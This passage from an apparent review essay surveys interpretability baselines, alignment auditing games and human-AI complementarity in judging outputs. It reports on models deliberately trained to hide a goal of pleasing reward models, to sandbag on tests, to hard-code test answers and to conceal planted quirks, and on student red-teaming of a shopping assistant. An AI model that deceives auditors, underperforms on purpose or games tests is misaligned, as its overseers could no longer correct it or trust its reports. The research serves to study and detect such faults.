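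The quiz's wording and differences between the groups may explain part of the gap. One question used the word "weights", which the PatchLens tutorial never taught, and excluding that question cuts the gap to 0.91. The Transformer Explainer group had also started out more interested in learning about AI. But that group scored higher in every version of the analysis, and the PatchLens group still rated its own understanding slightly higher. PatchLens users rated themselves above their actual score on six of the nine topics, compared with one topic for Transformer Explainer users.

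The most striking difference is the number of people who wrote their own prompts. Lincroft and colleagues think the tutorial gave people reusable forms of question. For example, it included a prompt with a false pattern, and one participant adapted the idea into "Cats are made up of small mice. Dogs are made up of small". But every unit of the PatchLens tutorial suggested that learners try a prompt of their own, and PatchLens displays nothing until someone runs a prompt, whereas Transformer Explainer opens with an example on screen. The 21 people may partly have been doing what the tutorial suggested. Even so, good experiments start with good prompts, and the philosophy students had struggled to get beyond single prompts.

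### Two results that are easy to misread

Lincroft and colleagues also discuss a discouraging earlier study, *Thinking Like a Scientist* (Zhao, Michal and colleagues, 2025), in which 605 people received an interactive tutorial, the same tutorial as a static document, or no tutorial. Each person studied one of four topics. Average scores rose in every group on three topics but fell in every group on the fourth, language models. The fall was significant in the two groups that had a tutorial. Zhao and colleagues suggest that language models are less intuitive than topics such as fairness, and that learners need more guidance with them.

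A simpler explanation is that the two sets of quiz questions may have differed in difficulty. People in the interactive group who studied language models answered questions before the tutorial about a program that summarises scientific papers, and questions afterwards about a lawyer who uses a chatbot to draft a court brief. If the second set was harder, scores would fall even if people had learned something. On the fairness topic, scores rose from 0.39 to 0.75 among people who had no tutorial, a bigger rise than the one from 0.47 to 0.77 in the interactive group, which suggests that the second test on that topic was easier. Giving half the participants the two sets in the opposite order would address this problem.

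Comparing the groups' final scores avoids most of this problem. After adjusting for scores on the first test, Zhao and colleagues found no significant difference between the groups given the interactive tutorial, the static one or no tutorial. The study is therefore weak evidence that language models are an unusually hard subject to teach, or that interactive tutorials work. People who had either tutorial on language models rated their AI literacy significantly higher at the end, although their scores had gone down.

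ELIA, another tool for non-specialists, analyses a language model in three ways and displays the results as charts, which a second, larger model describes in ordinary language. *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA* (Eidt and Feldhus, 2026) reports a test on 18 computer science undergraduates, who answered three questions about each kind of analysis. Novices got 95 per cent right, intermediates 98 per cent and experts 100 per cent. The correlation between experience and score was 0.30, which was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.23). Eidt and Feldhus infer from this that ELIA reduced barriers to comprehension.

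The data do not support that inference. With 18 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.47 to be statistically significant. The 95 per cent confidence interval around 0.30 runs from roughly −0.2 to 0.7, so experience may have made no difference or a large one. The questions were also too easy for the experts to show what else they knew, since novices missed fewer than one in nine on average.

More basically, to show that a barrier fell, researchers have to know how high it was before. Eidt and Feldhus tested nobody beforehand and had no group that saw the charts without the AI's explanations. A better experiment would measure the gap between experts and novices under both conditions:

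*reduction in the barrier = (experts − novices, charts only) − (experts − novices, charts with explanations)*

If experts beat novices by 30 points with the charts alone and by 10 points with the explanations, the explanations would have narrowed the gap by 20 points. If the gap was only 5 points with the charts alone, the explanations could have narrowed it only slightly. The students also often asked the person running the session for help, which would have narrowed any gap.

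Eidt and Feldhus check whether the AI's explanations match the data, and 628 of 667 claims passed. Many were numerical claims that a program could compare directly with the charts. The model that wrote the explanations also judged their vaguer claims. In one example, it approved a statement about what the early layers of the model being explained do, because the statement fitted a "well-established general principle" about such layers. A claim can pass that kind of test and still be false of the particular model being explained.

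### Can a clear picture be false?

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found spots in its brain that appeared to respond to the emotions in the pictures. A scan contains thousands of spots, so some will match any pattern by chance, and the analysis had not corrected for this. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that research into the inner workings of AI models has the same problem, but worse.

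The paper describes an experiment on BERT, a language model, with random weights. Researchers fed it 300 sentences from film reviews and trained a simple classifier on its activations to tell positive reviews from negative ones. The classifier did better than chance, even though the network had learned nothing about films or language. One likely reason is that a sentence containing "awful" still produces different activations from one containing "superb", and the classifier can pick up that difference. A researcher who concluded from this result that the network understood sentiment would be wrong.

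*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar test of one of the field's main tools. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that breaks a model's activations down into a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once. Researchers hope that each feature will match a concept that people recognise. Korznikov and colleagues first made artificial data whose true features they knew. Three of the four leading designs accounted for about 71 per cent of the variation in the data but found only 7 to 9 per cent of the true features.

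The researchers then used activations from real models to compare fully trained autoencoders with versions in which some parts were frozen at random values. The random versions scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for the trained ones. When the researchers used the features to edit a model's behaviour, the random versions scored 0.73 and the trained ones 0.72. An interpretable set of features is therefore weak evidence that the autoencoder found the ones the model uses. The features can still be meaningful, because the activations came from models that had learned a great deal.

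Comparing a result with random networks is cheap. *The Dead Salmons* recommends running the same analysis on the real network and on a number *B* of randomised ones. If the real network beats all of them, then:

*p-value = 1 / (B + 1)*

With 20 randomised networks this is 1/21, just under the usual threshold of 0.05. But an explanation can pass this test even when several others fit equally well. Suppose two parts of a model each carry enough information to produce "Rome". A researcher who switches off either one alone will still see "Rome", and may conclude that neither matters. The paper calls this overdetermination and describes it as a deeper problem than chance findings. Bigger samples don't solve it, but experiments such as switching off both parts together can help.

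Experts can be misled too. Lan and colleagues describe two peer-reviewed papers that gave contradictory accounts of how small networks learn a type of mathematical operation. A third paper later found that each was partly right, and that the two were not comparable because they used different experimental methods. Studies that use activation patching can easily differ in method as well. Suppose a patch makes the model switch its answer from "Rome" to "Milan". A researcher who measures the gap between the scores for "Paris" and "Rome" will see a large effect, but one who measures the probability of "Paris" may see none.

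Lan and colleagues want researchers to keep reviewing findings after publication, on a shared platform for failed replications, small corrections and partial results. Much of this knowledge is scattered across forum posts and private messages. The discussions would lead to guidelines, and software would trace which claims depend on which evidence, so that if one result failed, all the claims that rely on it would be in doubt. The platform has no users yet, and Lan and colleagues concede that it would need many. Checking other people's work brings researchers little prestige, and the proposed reward, a public portfolio of reviews, may not change that.

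Lan and colleagues argue that even if a method is judged only by whether it works, someone has to define "works" and check that the test resembles real use. This is their reply to researchers who would say it hardly matters whether a feature is real in some deeper sense, as long as an engineer can use it to make a model more polite. *The Dead Salmons* adds that a test of usefulness also needs a random comparison. The autoencoder results show why, because random features did just as well at editing as the trained ones, which scored 0.72. An engineer who saw only that score might have called the trained features a success.

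*The Dead Salmons* cites studies in which many incompatible explanations remained even after researchers kept only the simplest accurate ones, which weakens others' hope that the simplest explanation will usually be right. Some also worry that standards would come too early and stifle a young field. Lan and colleagues answer that the guidelines should be few and open to revision. That seems reasonable for a rule such as "compare with a random network", which takes little effort and rules out no line of research. Support for higher standards is also growing, and Barez and colleagues cite several recent calls for researchers to make claims that others can reproduce and could prove wrong.

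*The Dead Salmons* exempts studies of usability from its recommendations, because they measure what people understand and not whether an explanation is true to the model. But if the explanation is false, people can understand it and still be wrong about the model. Researchers could test for this by showing some participants output from a randomised network. If those participants found the display just as clear and did just as well on a quiz as participants who saw the real model's output, neither their ratings nor their scores would be evidence that the display had taught anyone about the model. Researchers could also plant a known fault in a model and see whether people who use the tool can find it.

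## Do auditing tools help investigators find hidden faults?

Some auditing tools help investigators find faults that they would miss by chatting with a model, while others make investigators perform worse. The results depend heavily on how researchers planted the fault in the model. Most of the figures come from AI investigators, because human auditors are scarce and can play a given auditing game only once.

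An alignment audit is an investigation into whether a model has unintended aims or behaviours. When auditors examine an ordinary model, nobody can mark their work, since nobody has a complete list of its faults. If they find nothing, the model may be sound or they may have missed something. In an auditing game, a red team trains a fault into a model and keeps it secret. A blue team investigates the model with an agreed set of tools and reports what it thinks is wrong, and the red team compares the report with what it planted. Researchers can then measure a tool much as they measure an explanation:

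*uplift from a tool = P(fault found | with the tool) − P(fault found | without it)*

A blue team succeeds if it finds and explains a fault, but it may still be unable to predict the model's other behaviour or repair the model.

### Four human teams

Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes a game in which Samuel Marks and colleagues gave four teams of researchers the same model, which had a hidden fault. The fault involved reward models, AI systems that imitate human judges by scoring a chatbot's answers during training. The red team invented 52 mistakes that reward models might make, such as giving high scores to any recipe that contains chocolate. It trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on made-up documents describing all 52, then trained it to exploit 47 of them.

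The model also exploited the other five. The 52 behaviours have nothing in common except that reward models supposedly like them, so the red team could be confident that the model had acquired a general aim of pleasing reward models and not just 47 separate habits. The model readily disclosed this aim when asked, which would have let investigators find it quickly, so the red team also trained it never to admit the reason for its behaviour.

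After a period of open investigation, each blue team learned of one odd behaviour and had to explain its cause and list other behaviours with the same cause. The three teams that could search a sample of the training data all succeeded. The fourth, which had only black-box access and no data, failed.

The teams catalogued the model's quirks and asked it to rate its own character (it gave itself 8.5 out of 10 for sycophancy). They also wrote the start of its answer as if it were a private note about what not to mention, and the model sometimes continued by mentioning reward models. They made their breakthrough when they found the few training documents about reward models' mistakes, from which they could get the whole list. A team without access to the training data could notice chocolate in a sushi recipe, but if it asked why, the model might say that chocolate added depth of flavour.

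The quickest success took one researcher 90 minutes. The team used a sparse autoencoder to see which features were active when the model read a sentence about an AI with "potentially concerning behaviors", and one of those features led to the incriminating documents. Anthropic's researchers then typed the same sentence into an ordinary search of the training data and found the documents equally well, so the success is weaker evidence for interpretability than it first seemed.

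The autoencoder did better when the researchers started from a symptom, such as the model putting chocolate in an omelette recipe. Searching the data for text similar to that recipe turned up only recipes. But the features active while the model wrote it included one for reward models' mistakes, and by switching such features on and off, the researchers showed that these features caused the chocolate to appear. This is good evidence that the tool can trace a cause, although the researchers ran the test after the game, when they already knew the answer.

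With only four teams, three successes are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 19 to 99 per cent. If access made no difference and one team was bound to fail, there would be a one in four chance that it was the black-box team. That team lacked both the data and a view of the model's internals, so the result alone cannot show which it needed, although Anthropic emphasises the data. Anthropic advises against drawing strong conclusions from comparing the teams, and notes that there may be no small set of documents that fully explains a real fault. The game does show that people can uncover an aim that a model has been trained to conceal.

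A larger game, described in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), had similar limits. A single blue team examined ten models to find those that were sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming on tests. Results from one team were not enough to establish a detection rate, and several techniques looked promising only after the researchers knew which models were sandbagging.

Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, rebuilt Anthropic's model on Llama 3.3 70B, whose weights are public. Two tricks that had sometimes exposed the original model's secret, including having it write the user's side of the conversation, almost never worked on the new one. An autoencoder found a feature that was active when the model wrote that July has 31.0 days, recommended films for no reason or showed other planted habits. The same feature also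 responded to chemistry and other technical subjects, so an auditor might well have passed over it. Sheshadri and colleagues did not run the auditing game with people and say they do not know whether the feature would have helped them.

### AuditBench and its AI investigator

Researchers can restart an AI investigator from scratch as many times as they like. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that an AI investigator succeeded in 13 per cent of runs on Anthropic's original model. It tended to fixate on its early ideas. When another program pooled the findings of many investigators, the success rate rose to 42 per cent.

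*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) used an AI investigator to compare tools on 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. For example, some flatter every user, some quietly favour Russia's interests when discussing policy, and some give only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic. The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the model, and in 12 of the 13 configurations it also had an extra tool. It then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and succeeded if any was right. In each configuration it investigated every model 16 times, for a total of 896 runs.

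| Tool | What it does | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Text completion with generated prompts | The model continues plain text, outside any conversation | 58.0% |
| User sampling with generated prompts | The model writes the user's message | 53.2% |
| Prefilling with generated prompts | The model continues an answer whose opening somebody else wrote | 51.6% |
| Ordinary chat only | The investigator asks questions | 35.5% |
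| Petri transcripts | The investigator reads conversations that another AI auditor has already held with the model | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | The tool pushes the model's activations towards those of an honest answer | 22.3% |

The top three tools need only black-box access. They worked because a second AI model wrote up to 100 varied prompts at a time. When the investigator had to write its own prompts, the same three techniques scored between 34.5 and 35.0 per cent, no better than chat.

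These averages combine very different results, depending on how Sheshadri and colleagues trained the models. Half the models learned their behaviour from documents describing it, and half from conversations demonstrating it. All were then trained to conceal it. The milder concealment training had the model practise evasive answers, and the tougher version also gave it examples of confessions to avoid. Across all the tools, the investigator succeeded in 51.3 per cent of runs on models trained with documents and mild concealment, but in only 22.2 per cent on those trained with conversations and tough concealment. On the latter group, nine of the 12 tools did worse than chat, and the best beat chat by only 2.1 percentage points.

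White-box tools followed the same pattern. They raised the success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on average on the easiest models, but lowered it by three or four points on models with tough concealment training. Testing them only on the easiest models would therefore have given a misleadingly favourable result.

A tool could make a large difference in individual cases. One model was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when it discussed specific laws. The investigator discovered this in one of 16 runs with chat alone. It succeeded in eight runs with a sparse autoencoder, whose features pointed to AI governance, and in 15 with prefilling using generated prompts.

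### Why good evidence may not help

Sheshadri and colleagues also checked how informative each tool's output was without the investigator. Some tools produced good evidence but did not improve the investigator's results. They call this the tool-to-agent gap and suggest three causes.

The investigator never tried plain text completion in two thirds of the runs that offered it. When it had prefilling, it often started the model's response with words the model would probably have chosen anyway.

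Tools could also distract the investigator. Investigators that read the Petri transcripts questioned the model about a third as often as those with chat alone, and half of them used their questions to follow up ideas from the transcripts. Honesty steering was worse, because the steered models often reported faults they did not have, and the investigator then looked for those faults.

Finally, the investigator could see a clue and not know what it meant. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing in the answers to the tests. The autoencoder showed features about the input and output formats of competitive programming, which are close to the fault, but the investigator responded with general questions about puzzles and code. Recognising that a clue fits a known fault is much easier than thinking of the fault from the clue.

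These results are about an AI investigator and do not directly show how people would perform. People plausibly share some of the problems. The data scientists whom Kaur and colleagues studied trusted charts they could not accurately describe, and in Engelbart's terms AuditBench mostly supplied artefacts without the accompanying methods and training. A human auditor could get bored reading dozens of transcripts, but could also be better at guessing what a strange clue means. Three of Anthropic's four human teams solved a game that an AI investigator solved in 13 per cent of runs, though the conditions may have differed. In December 2025 *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* still judged people better at detection, but a year of progress in AI may have changed that. Sheshadri and colleagues expect that better investigators may need less help to use a tool well.

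### Seventy-one student auditors

Park, Barreto and colleagues (2026), in *Who Does What in AI Auditing?*, tested people but did not plant any faults. They asked 71 students, most of whom had never done red teaming, to make an AI shopping assistant fail. Each student spent 12 minutes working alone and 12 minutes working with three AI agents, and about half worked alone first. One agent suggested messages to send, such as asking which supplements would control the blood sugar of the sender's mother, who cannot afford her medicine. A second agent read the finished conversation and flagged possible failures, and the third drafted a report.

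With the agents, students' average success rate rose from 4.0 to 14.2 per cent. Thirty students did better with help, six did worse, and 35 had no success either way. Individual results are weak evidence, because each student made only about four attempts in 12 minutes, so a single success could raise their rate from 0 to 25 per cent. With help, students also tried an average of 3.3 kinds of attack instead of 2.5, although as a group they had already covered every kind without it.

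However, the students decided for themselves whether an attempt had succeeded, and in the assisted condition they could see an AI agent's verdict as they decided. The agent flagged a failure in 275 of 310 attempts, and the students chose the same category of failure in 264 of those 275. They rated 43 per cent of assisted attempts as high or critical in severity, compared with 14 per cent of unassisted ones. Of the 160 reports submitted where a draft was available, 150 were unedited. One student admitted that they did not "spend much time actually thinking about it".

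Attempts that the students wrote themselves succeeded 4.4 per cent of the time without the agents and 12.9 per cent when the agents were available. Park and colleagues cautiously suggest that students had learned from the suggested attacks, and several students described doing so. The flags may also have made students more willing to count an attempt as a success, though they did so for only 51 of the 310 assisted attempts. To separate better attacks from more generous marking, experts would have to judge the conversations without knowing whether the agents had been available, as Park and colleagues recommend.

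Twenty-four students said the suggestions helped them think of attacks they might not have imagined, six said the suggestions anchored their later attempts, and twenty-one ignored them. Park and colleagues also interviewed four professionals who evaluate AI systems. These professionals wanted to be able to rerun a successful attack after a fix. They also wanted to test the auditing agents, and one said their jobs "are to manage the red teaming agents."

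### Are planted faults like real ones?

The main objection to auditing games is that a planted fault may be much easier to find than one that arises by itself. Researchers usually plant a fault by fine-tuning, which means giving a finished model some further training, and they usually use data on one narrow subject. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) examined 33 models made this way. For each one, the researchers fed random web text to the model and to the original it came from, and compared the activations on the first few tokens:

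*trace = average(activations after fine-tuning) − average(activations before)*

The trace was related to the planted subject even though the web text was not. When the researchers added the trace to the activations of a model trained to love cats and asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist, the model began writing about a "cozy cat coffee". An AI investigator that could see such traces identified the details of the training over 30 times better than one that could only chat with the model. If ordinary training leaves no such trace, a tool that relies on it will do well in auditing games but badly in practice.

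Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, tested how much the method used to plant a quirk affects how easily it is found. They used seven methods to train harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food, into small models, and adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. They then tried to recover the quirks with four white-box tools. An AI investigator using one of these tools, an activation oracle (a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations), identified the quirk 41.1 per cent of the time on average. The rate fell to 16.3 per cent when a fresh model had learned the quirk only by imitating the answers of a model that already had it. Quirks built into a model's original training, which is closer to how real faults arise, were also among the hardest to find.

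There is no simple remedy. *Narrow Finetuning* found that mixing unrelated data into the training mostly removed the trace. But when Szablewski and colleagues ran eight comparisons, mixing made the quirk harder for the oracle to reveal in two, made it easier in two, and made little difference in four. They recommend testing every tool on models made in many different ways, which AuditBench did to some extent.

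Investigators can also study faults that nobody planted. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, looked for odd behaviour that had arisen by itself in ordinary models and found its causes by editing the prompts. For example, the model Gemma misread a short piece of code that picks a random number. In 26 of 30 attempts, it gave the range as 2 to 9, when the code could also return 10 or 11. When the researchers renamed the code's two parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", it made the mistake only once in 30 attempts, so the misleading names were the cause.

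An AI predictor then had to say whether a given edit would change the model's behaviour. It did no better with activation oracles, sparse autoencoders or a third tool that describes activations in words than with the conversation alone, although all three kinds of tool had helped in auditing games. Karvonen and colleagues plausibly suggest that this is because a planted secret shows up as a concept that is out of place, whereas the cause of a natural behaviour is usually already in the prompt. The third tool's descriptions usually included both the cause and the behaviour, but they explicitly stated that one caused the other for only 0.6 per cent of the edits that changed the behaviour. The test excluded methods that change the model's internals, such as activation patching, because using them would come close to running the experiment whose result the predictor had to guess.

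Planted faults can also make a tool look worse than it is. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, point out that careless fine-tuning damages a model. In one published set, models that had learned to answer only "yes" or "no" produced no explanation at all when asked for one, so an auditor who questioned them learned less than from an undamaged model. In another set of 19 models, logit lens, which reads off the words a model favours at an intermediate layer, revealed the quirk better in models that had kept more of their general knowledge. The correlation was 0.76. Wang and colleagues propose to limit the damage by blending the altered model with the original:

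*weights of the test model = (1 − q) × original weights + q × altered weights*

The fault is at full strength when *q* is 1 and gone when *q* is 0. Researchers choose a value in between that keeps the fault while restoring most of the model's other abilities. Wang and colleagues used this method on models with more realistic faults, such as a tendency to diagnose rheumatoid arthritis because the patient is a woman.

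A fault may also be too weak for an auditing game to be a fair test. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 of the AuditBench models, in versions built on a smaller base model, Qwen 3 14B. To pass, a model had to show its stated behaviour in more than half of the situations meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than the original model did. Only seven passed, so an investigator who missed the fault in one of the other six might have had little to find.

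One reply to the main objection is that a tool that cannot find even an easy planted fault is unlikely to find a natural one. This is reasonable if the model clearly shows the fault and is otherwise undamaged, which researchers can check before the game starts. A tool's success is harder to interpret, because it may depend on a trace that only fine-tuning leaves. Text completion had the highest score in AuditBench, 58.0 per cent, but it did best on models that had learned their faults from documents. The AuditBench results are therefore a better reason to distrust honesty steering than to rely on text completion.

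## Can people judge AI outputs better with help from AI?

People usually judge AI outputs better with help from AI than alone, but on average they do not judge them better than the AI does by itself. In the few experiments where people and AI together did better than either alone, the gain was small and depended on knowing in advance which of the AI's answers to doubt.

Developers rely on people's judgements to train and test models, but some answers are too long or too technical for a person to check alone. If an AI helps, the person also has to judge the help. In a study by Park and colleagues, student auditors nearly always agreed with their AI agent, but nobody knew how often the agent was right. Other researchers have used questions with known answers, so they can tell when people were right to agree.

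### What a gain requires

Complementarity means that people and AI together do better than either does alone. Suppose a person scores 60 per cent alone and 70 per cent with advice from an AI that scores 80. The advice has helped the person, but this is not complementarity, because the AI alone would have given more correct answers.

One way to seek complementarity is to give people AI assistance and let them decide. The danger is over-reliance, which means accepting an AI's answer when it is wrong. Another way is hybridisation, or dividing cases between people and AI according to which is expected to judge each case better. The gain from hybridisation is easy to calculate:

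*gain over the AI alone = share of cases sent to people × (people's accuracy on those cases − the AI's accuracy on them)*

People can therefore be worse than the AI overall and still improve the results, as long as they do better than the AI on the cases they receive. Someone also has to pick out those cases. Suppose an AI gets 90 of 100 cases right and a person gets 80, including six of the ten the AI gets wrong. Sending the person those ten cases would raise the total to 96, while sending ten at random would lower it to about 89.

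Hybridisation can only choose between the person's answer and the AI's, so it can't help when both are wrong. Assistance is less limited because people and AI who exchange information may arrive at an answer that neither had proposed, as *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) points out.

### A gain on fact-checking

The clearest success comes from *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study in which people and an AI checked the accuracy of 1,918 sentences. The sentences came from the chatbot Gemini's answers to real users, and trained fact-checkers had already labelled each one accurate or inaccurate. The AI split each sentence into claims, searched the web, picked out quotations, explained its reasoning and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times on each sentence, discarded badly formatted runs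 and took the majority verdict. They used the share of runs that agreed with the majority as the AI's confidence.

| Who judged the sentences | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One person | 75.1% |
| Majority vote of several people | 80.6% |
| AI alone | 87.7% |
| Hybrid, people working without help | 89.3% |
| Hybrid, people seeing the AI's evidence but not its verdict | 91.3% |

The hybrid used the AI's verdict unless its confidence was 0.62 or lower, which left 280 sentences for people. On those, the AI was right 60.5 per cent of the time, and the majority vote of people working without help was right 71.3 per cent of the time. The gain was therefore:

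*280/1,918 × (71.3 − 60.5) = 0.146 × 10.8 ≈ 1.6 percentage points*

That accounts for the rise from 87.7 to 89.3 per cent, or about 30 more sentences judged correctly. Jain and colleagues chose the cut-off of 0.62 using the same sentences on which they reported the result, so the gain might be smaller on new sentences. A range of other cut-offs also gave higher accuracy than the AI's, so the whole gain is unlikely to be luck.

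### Why verdicts did harm

The researchers also tested nine kinds of assistance, each with a different group of people, on the 280 uncertain sentences. Individuals without help got 67.3 per cent right. Only one kind of assistance raised that significantly, to 73.3 per cent. It gave people the AI's search results and selected quotations, without its reasoning or verdict.

This is because the effect of the help depended on whether the AI had judged the sentence correctly. When the AI was right, the quotations raised people's accuracy from 71.3 to 79.3 per cent. When it was wrong, people did about as well with the quotations (64.0 per cent) as without help (61.5 per cent). People who also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict reached 86 per cent when the AI was right. But they averaged only 69.8 per cent overall, which implies that they scored about 45 per cent when it was wrong, so the large gain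 and the large loss nearly cancelled out.

People can accept an AI's verdict without checking it, but if they see only quotations, they have to reach their own conclusion. The quotations may also be useful when the AI has drawn the wrong conclusion from them. Hybridisation makes the problem with verdicts worse because it sends people the sentences on which the AI is least reliable. The AI misjudged about four in ten of these sentences, and people working alone judged them more accurately.

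Confidence scores did not prevent over-reliance, even though every score on these sentences was low. People who saw a verdict with its score did significantly worse on the AI's mistakes than people without help. People who saw only the verdict also did worse, but the difference fell just short of significance, so the experiment does not show that the score itself caused the harm. Explicit warnings that the AI could be wrong did not prevent over-reliance either, nor did a bonus, equal to a participant's hourly pay, for getting at least 80 per cent right.

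### Why practice reduced the benefit

Jain and colleagues later returned to the same pool of people, who by then had more experience of checking facts. Without help, individuals now got 82.7 per cent of all the sentences right, up from 75.1. On the 280 uncertain ones they got 74.1 per cent. The AI's quotations no longer made a significant difference, and showing the AI's full output, including its verdict and confidence, lowered accuracy to 70.0 per cent.

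Practised checkers had probably learned to find good evidence themselves, so they gained less from being given it. Bad verdicts from the AI could also reduce their accuracy more, because they would have judged more of those sentences correctly on their own. Help that suits a beginner may therefore hold back the same person a few months later, even if relying on it hasn't weakened their skills.

The highest score in the table, 91.3 per cent, came from an experiment that the researchers had opened to people who had taken part before, so that they could collect enough judgements for a majority vote. In the later round, hybrids reached 90.3 per cent with unaided people and 90.5 per cent with people who saw the evidence. Part of the apparent benefit of evidence may therefore have come from practice, though the two rounds collected different numbers of votes per sentence and are not strictly comparable.

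### Knowing which answers to doubt

Fact-checking was well suited to combining human and AI judgements because the AI's confidence was a good guide to its accuracy. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), whose team overlapped with the previous one, tried a wider range of tasks. They collected 1,886 questions on specialist knowledge, facts, long documents and deception, and put them to GPT-5-mini and about 420 people. They left out one set of 300 questions that was too easy for the AI. On the 952 questions kept for the final test, people's majority vote scored 49.9 per cent and the AI scored 68.9 per cent. The best hybrid scored 69.3 per cent, which is about four more correct answers than the AI alone.

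A gain that small could easily be due to chance. Xu and colleagues estimate that their study had a 5.4 per cent probability of detecting an effect of that size, barely more than the 5 per cent probability that a test with the usual threshold would report an effect when there is none.

People were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9 per cent of questions, so even perfect routing between them would have reached about 78 per cent accuracy. The hybrid achieved less than a twentieth of the possible gain, because the AI's confidence was a poor guide to which of its answers were wrong.

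To measure how well an AI's confidence predicts whether it is right, researchers can pair questions it answered correctly with questions it got wrong, and count how often it was more confident about the correct answer. A score of 50 per cent is no better than chance. GPT-5-mini's confidence scored about 80 per cent across the whole collection but only about 50 per cent on deception, where the task was to say whether an AI assistant in a transcript was behaving suspiciously. Adjusting the confidence levels can't fix this. If an AI reports 90 per cent confidence in both its right and wrong answers, researchers can relabel them all as 60 per cent, but they still won't know which ones to check.

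Detecting deception is also where people contributed most. In conversations where an assistant was secretly trying to get a user to do something unsafe, people noticed manipulation, while the AI noticed technical threats. In transcripts of AI agents carrying out hidden sabotage, people caught the kinds that resembled everyday fraud, while the AI caught the kinds buried in routine operations.

Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) designed a larger follow-up, *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, to give people more room to contribute. They assembled 3,957 items related to AI safety from eight collections, keeping only collections on which their screening models scored below 70 per cent. Groups of three people scored 62.5 per cent on these items, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet scored 65.3 per cent. The scores are close partly because of how the researchers chose the items, so they are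 weak evidence of how people and AI compare in general.

People were right where Sonnet was wrong on 12.7 per cent of the items, so a router that always chose the right source would have reached 78.0 per cent. The researchers tried 260 combinations of item collection, confidence signal, adjustment method and pairing of people with a model. For each combination they picked the routing rule that did best on the test, but the average result was still 0.3 points below that of the people or the model alone, whichever was better. Choosing the rule after seeing the test results should have raised the hybrids' scores, so this is fairly strong evidence against the methods they tested.

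Some of those methods examined a model's internals, directly testing whether knowledge of its workings can show when to distrust it. Shi and colleagues trained classifiers on the internal activity of a small open model, Qwen 3.5 9B, to predict whether its answers were right. Routing with these predictions helped on some collections but not others, and no method consistently beat the better of the two sources. A larger model might give clearer signals, but the researchers did not test one this way.

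A second AI would not have fully replaced the people. The mistakes of Sonnet and Google's Gemini were more correlated with each other (0.60) than with people's (0.41). Perfect routing between the two models would have reached 74.9 per cent on a held-out part of the data, compared with 78 or 79 per cent for either model paired with people. People remain useful as a second opinion as long as their mistakes differ from the AI's.

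### How help removes useful disagreement

Shi and colleagues tested two kinds of AI help and found that people who received help repeated more of the AI's mistakes. In one kind, people saw up to three possible answers from Sonnet, in random order and each with a short argument. In the other, Gemini divided the task into smaller questions, filled in the answers it was confident about and left the rest to the person.

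| | No help | Three candidate answers | Divided task |
|---|---|---|---|
| People's accuracy on all items | 62.5% | 61.7% | 64.5% |
| Accuracy where Sonnet was wrong | 36.7% | 20.6% | – |
| Accuracy where Gemini was wrong | 36.2% | – | 21.8% |

Dividing the task raised people's overall accuracy by two points, but they caught two fifths fewer of Gemini's mistakes. Their accuracy fell by 14.4 points on the items Gemini got wrong and rose by 11.5 points on the items it got right. The average went up because Gemini got more items right than wrong, so overall accuracy alone would not show that people had become worse at catching its mistakes.

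People also missed more dangerous cases when they had help. When they judged detailed plans by AI agents, they recognised 89.7 per cent of the unsafe ones without help, 81.2 per cent with candidate answers and 84.9 per cent with a divided task. The comparisons are observational, so differences between the groups may explain part of these changes. Candidate answers also cut accuracy by 26 points on one set of factual questions, possibly because the assistants could not search the web.

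When Sonnet's preferred answer was wrong and another candidate was right, people who picked from the list of three candidates seldom chose the right one, although having alternatives should have made it easier to reject a bad first choice. On a test of lie detection, they chose the right one 11 per cent of the time, even though the screen didn't show which answer Sonnet preferred. In the tasks divided into smaller questions, Gemini often left people little to do. It had already filled in 96 per cent of the smaller questions in the tasks about culture.

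An earlier version of the candidate method had seemed more effective. Xu and colleagues showed people GPT-5-mini's two most likely answers to questions where the model was uncertain, and individuals' accuracy rose from 28.4 to 38.3 per cent, just above the AI's 37.7. Accuracy improved by 17.4 points where the AI was right and by a statistically insignificant 5.3 points where it was wrong. The researchers call this over-reliance. It was not over-reliance by Jain and colleagues' stricter measure, because people did no worse on the AI's mistakes than they had without help. But the results do show that people improved mostly by adopting correct suggestions, which adds little to what the AI could do alone.

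Their version of task division got all 17 items wrong across the three deception tests. GPT-5-mini broke each item into about nine smaller questions on average, people answered those it was unsure of, and it then combined the results. The sample is small, but random guessing on 17 yes-or-no questions would get every one wrong only about once in 131,000 attempts, so the failure was systematic. Given a suspicious conversation about gardening, GPT-5-mini wrote smaller questions about gardening and none about whether the assistant was acting suspiciously, so even perfect answers to them would not have answered the original question.

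The method did better on tasks that split naturally into parts, with gains of 25 points on questions about long texts and 10 points on factual searches. These results come from only 16 and 20 items, so they are promising at most.

### When people defer, nobody checks

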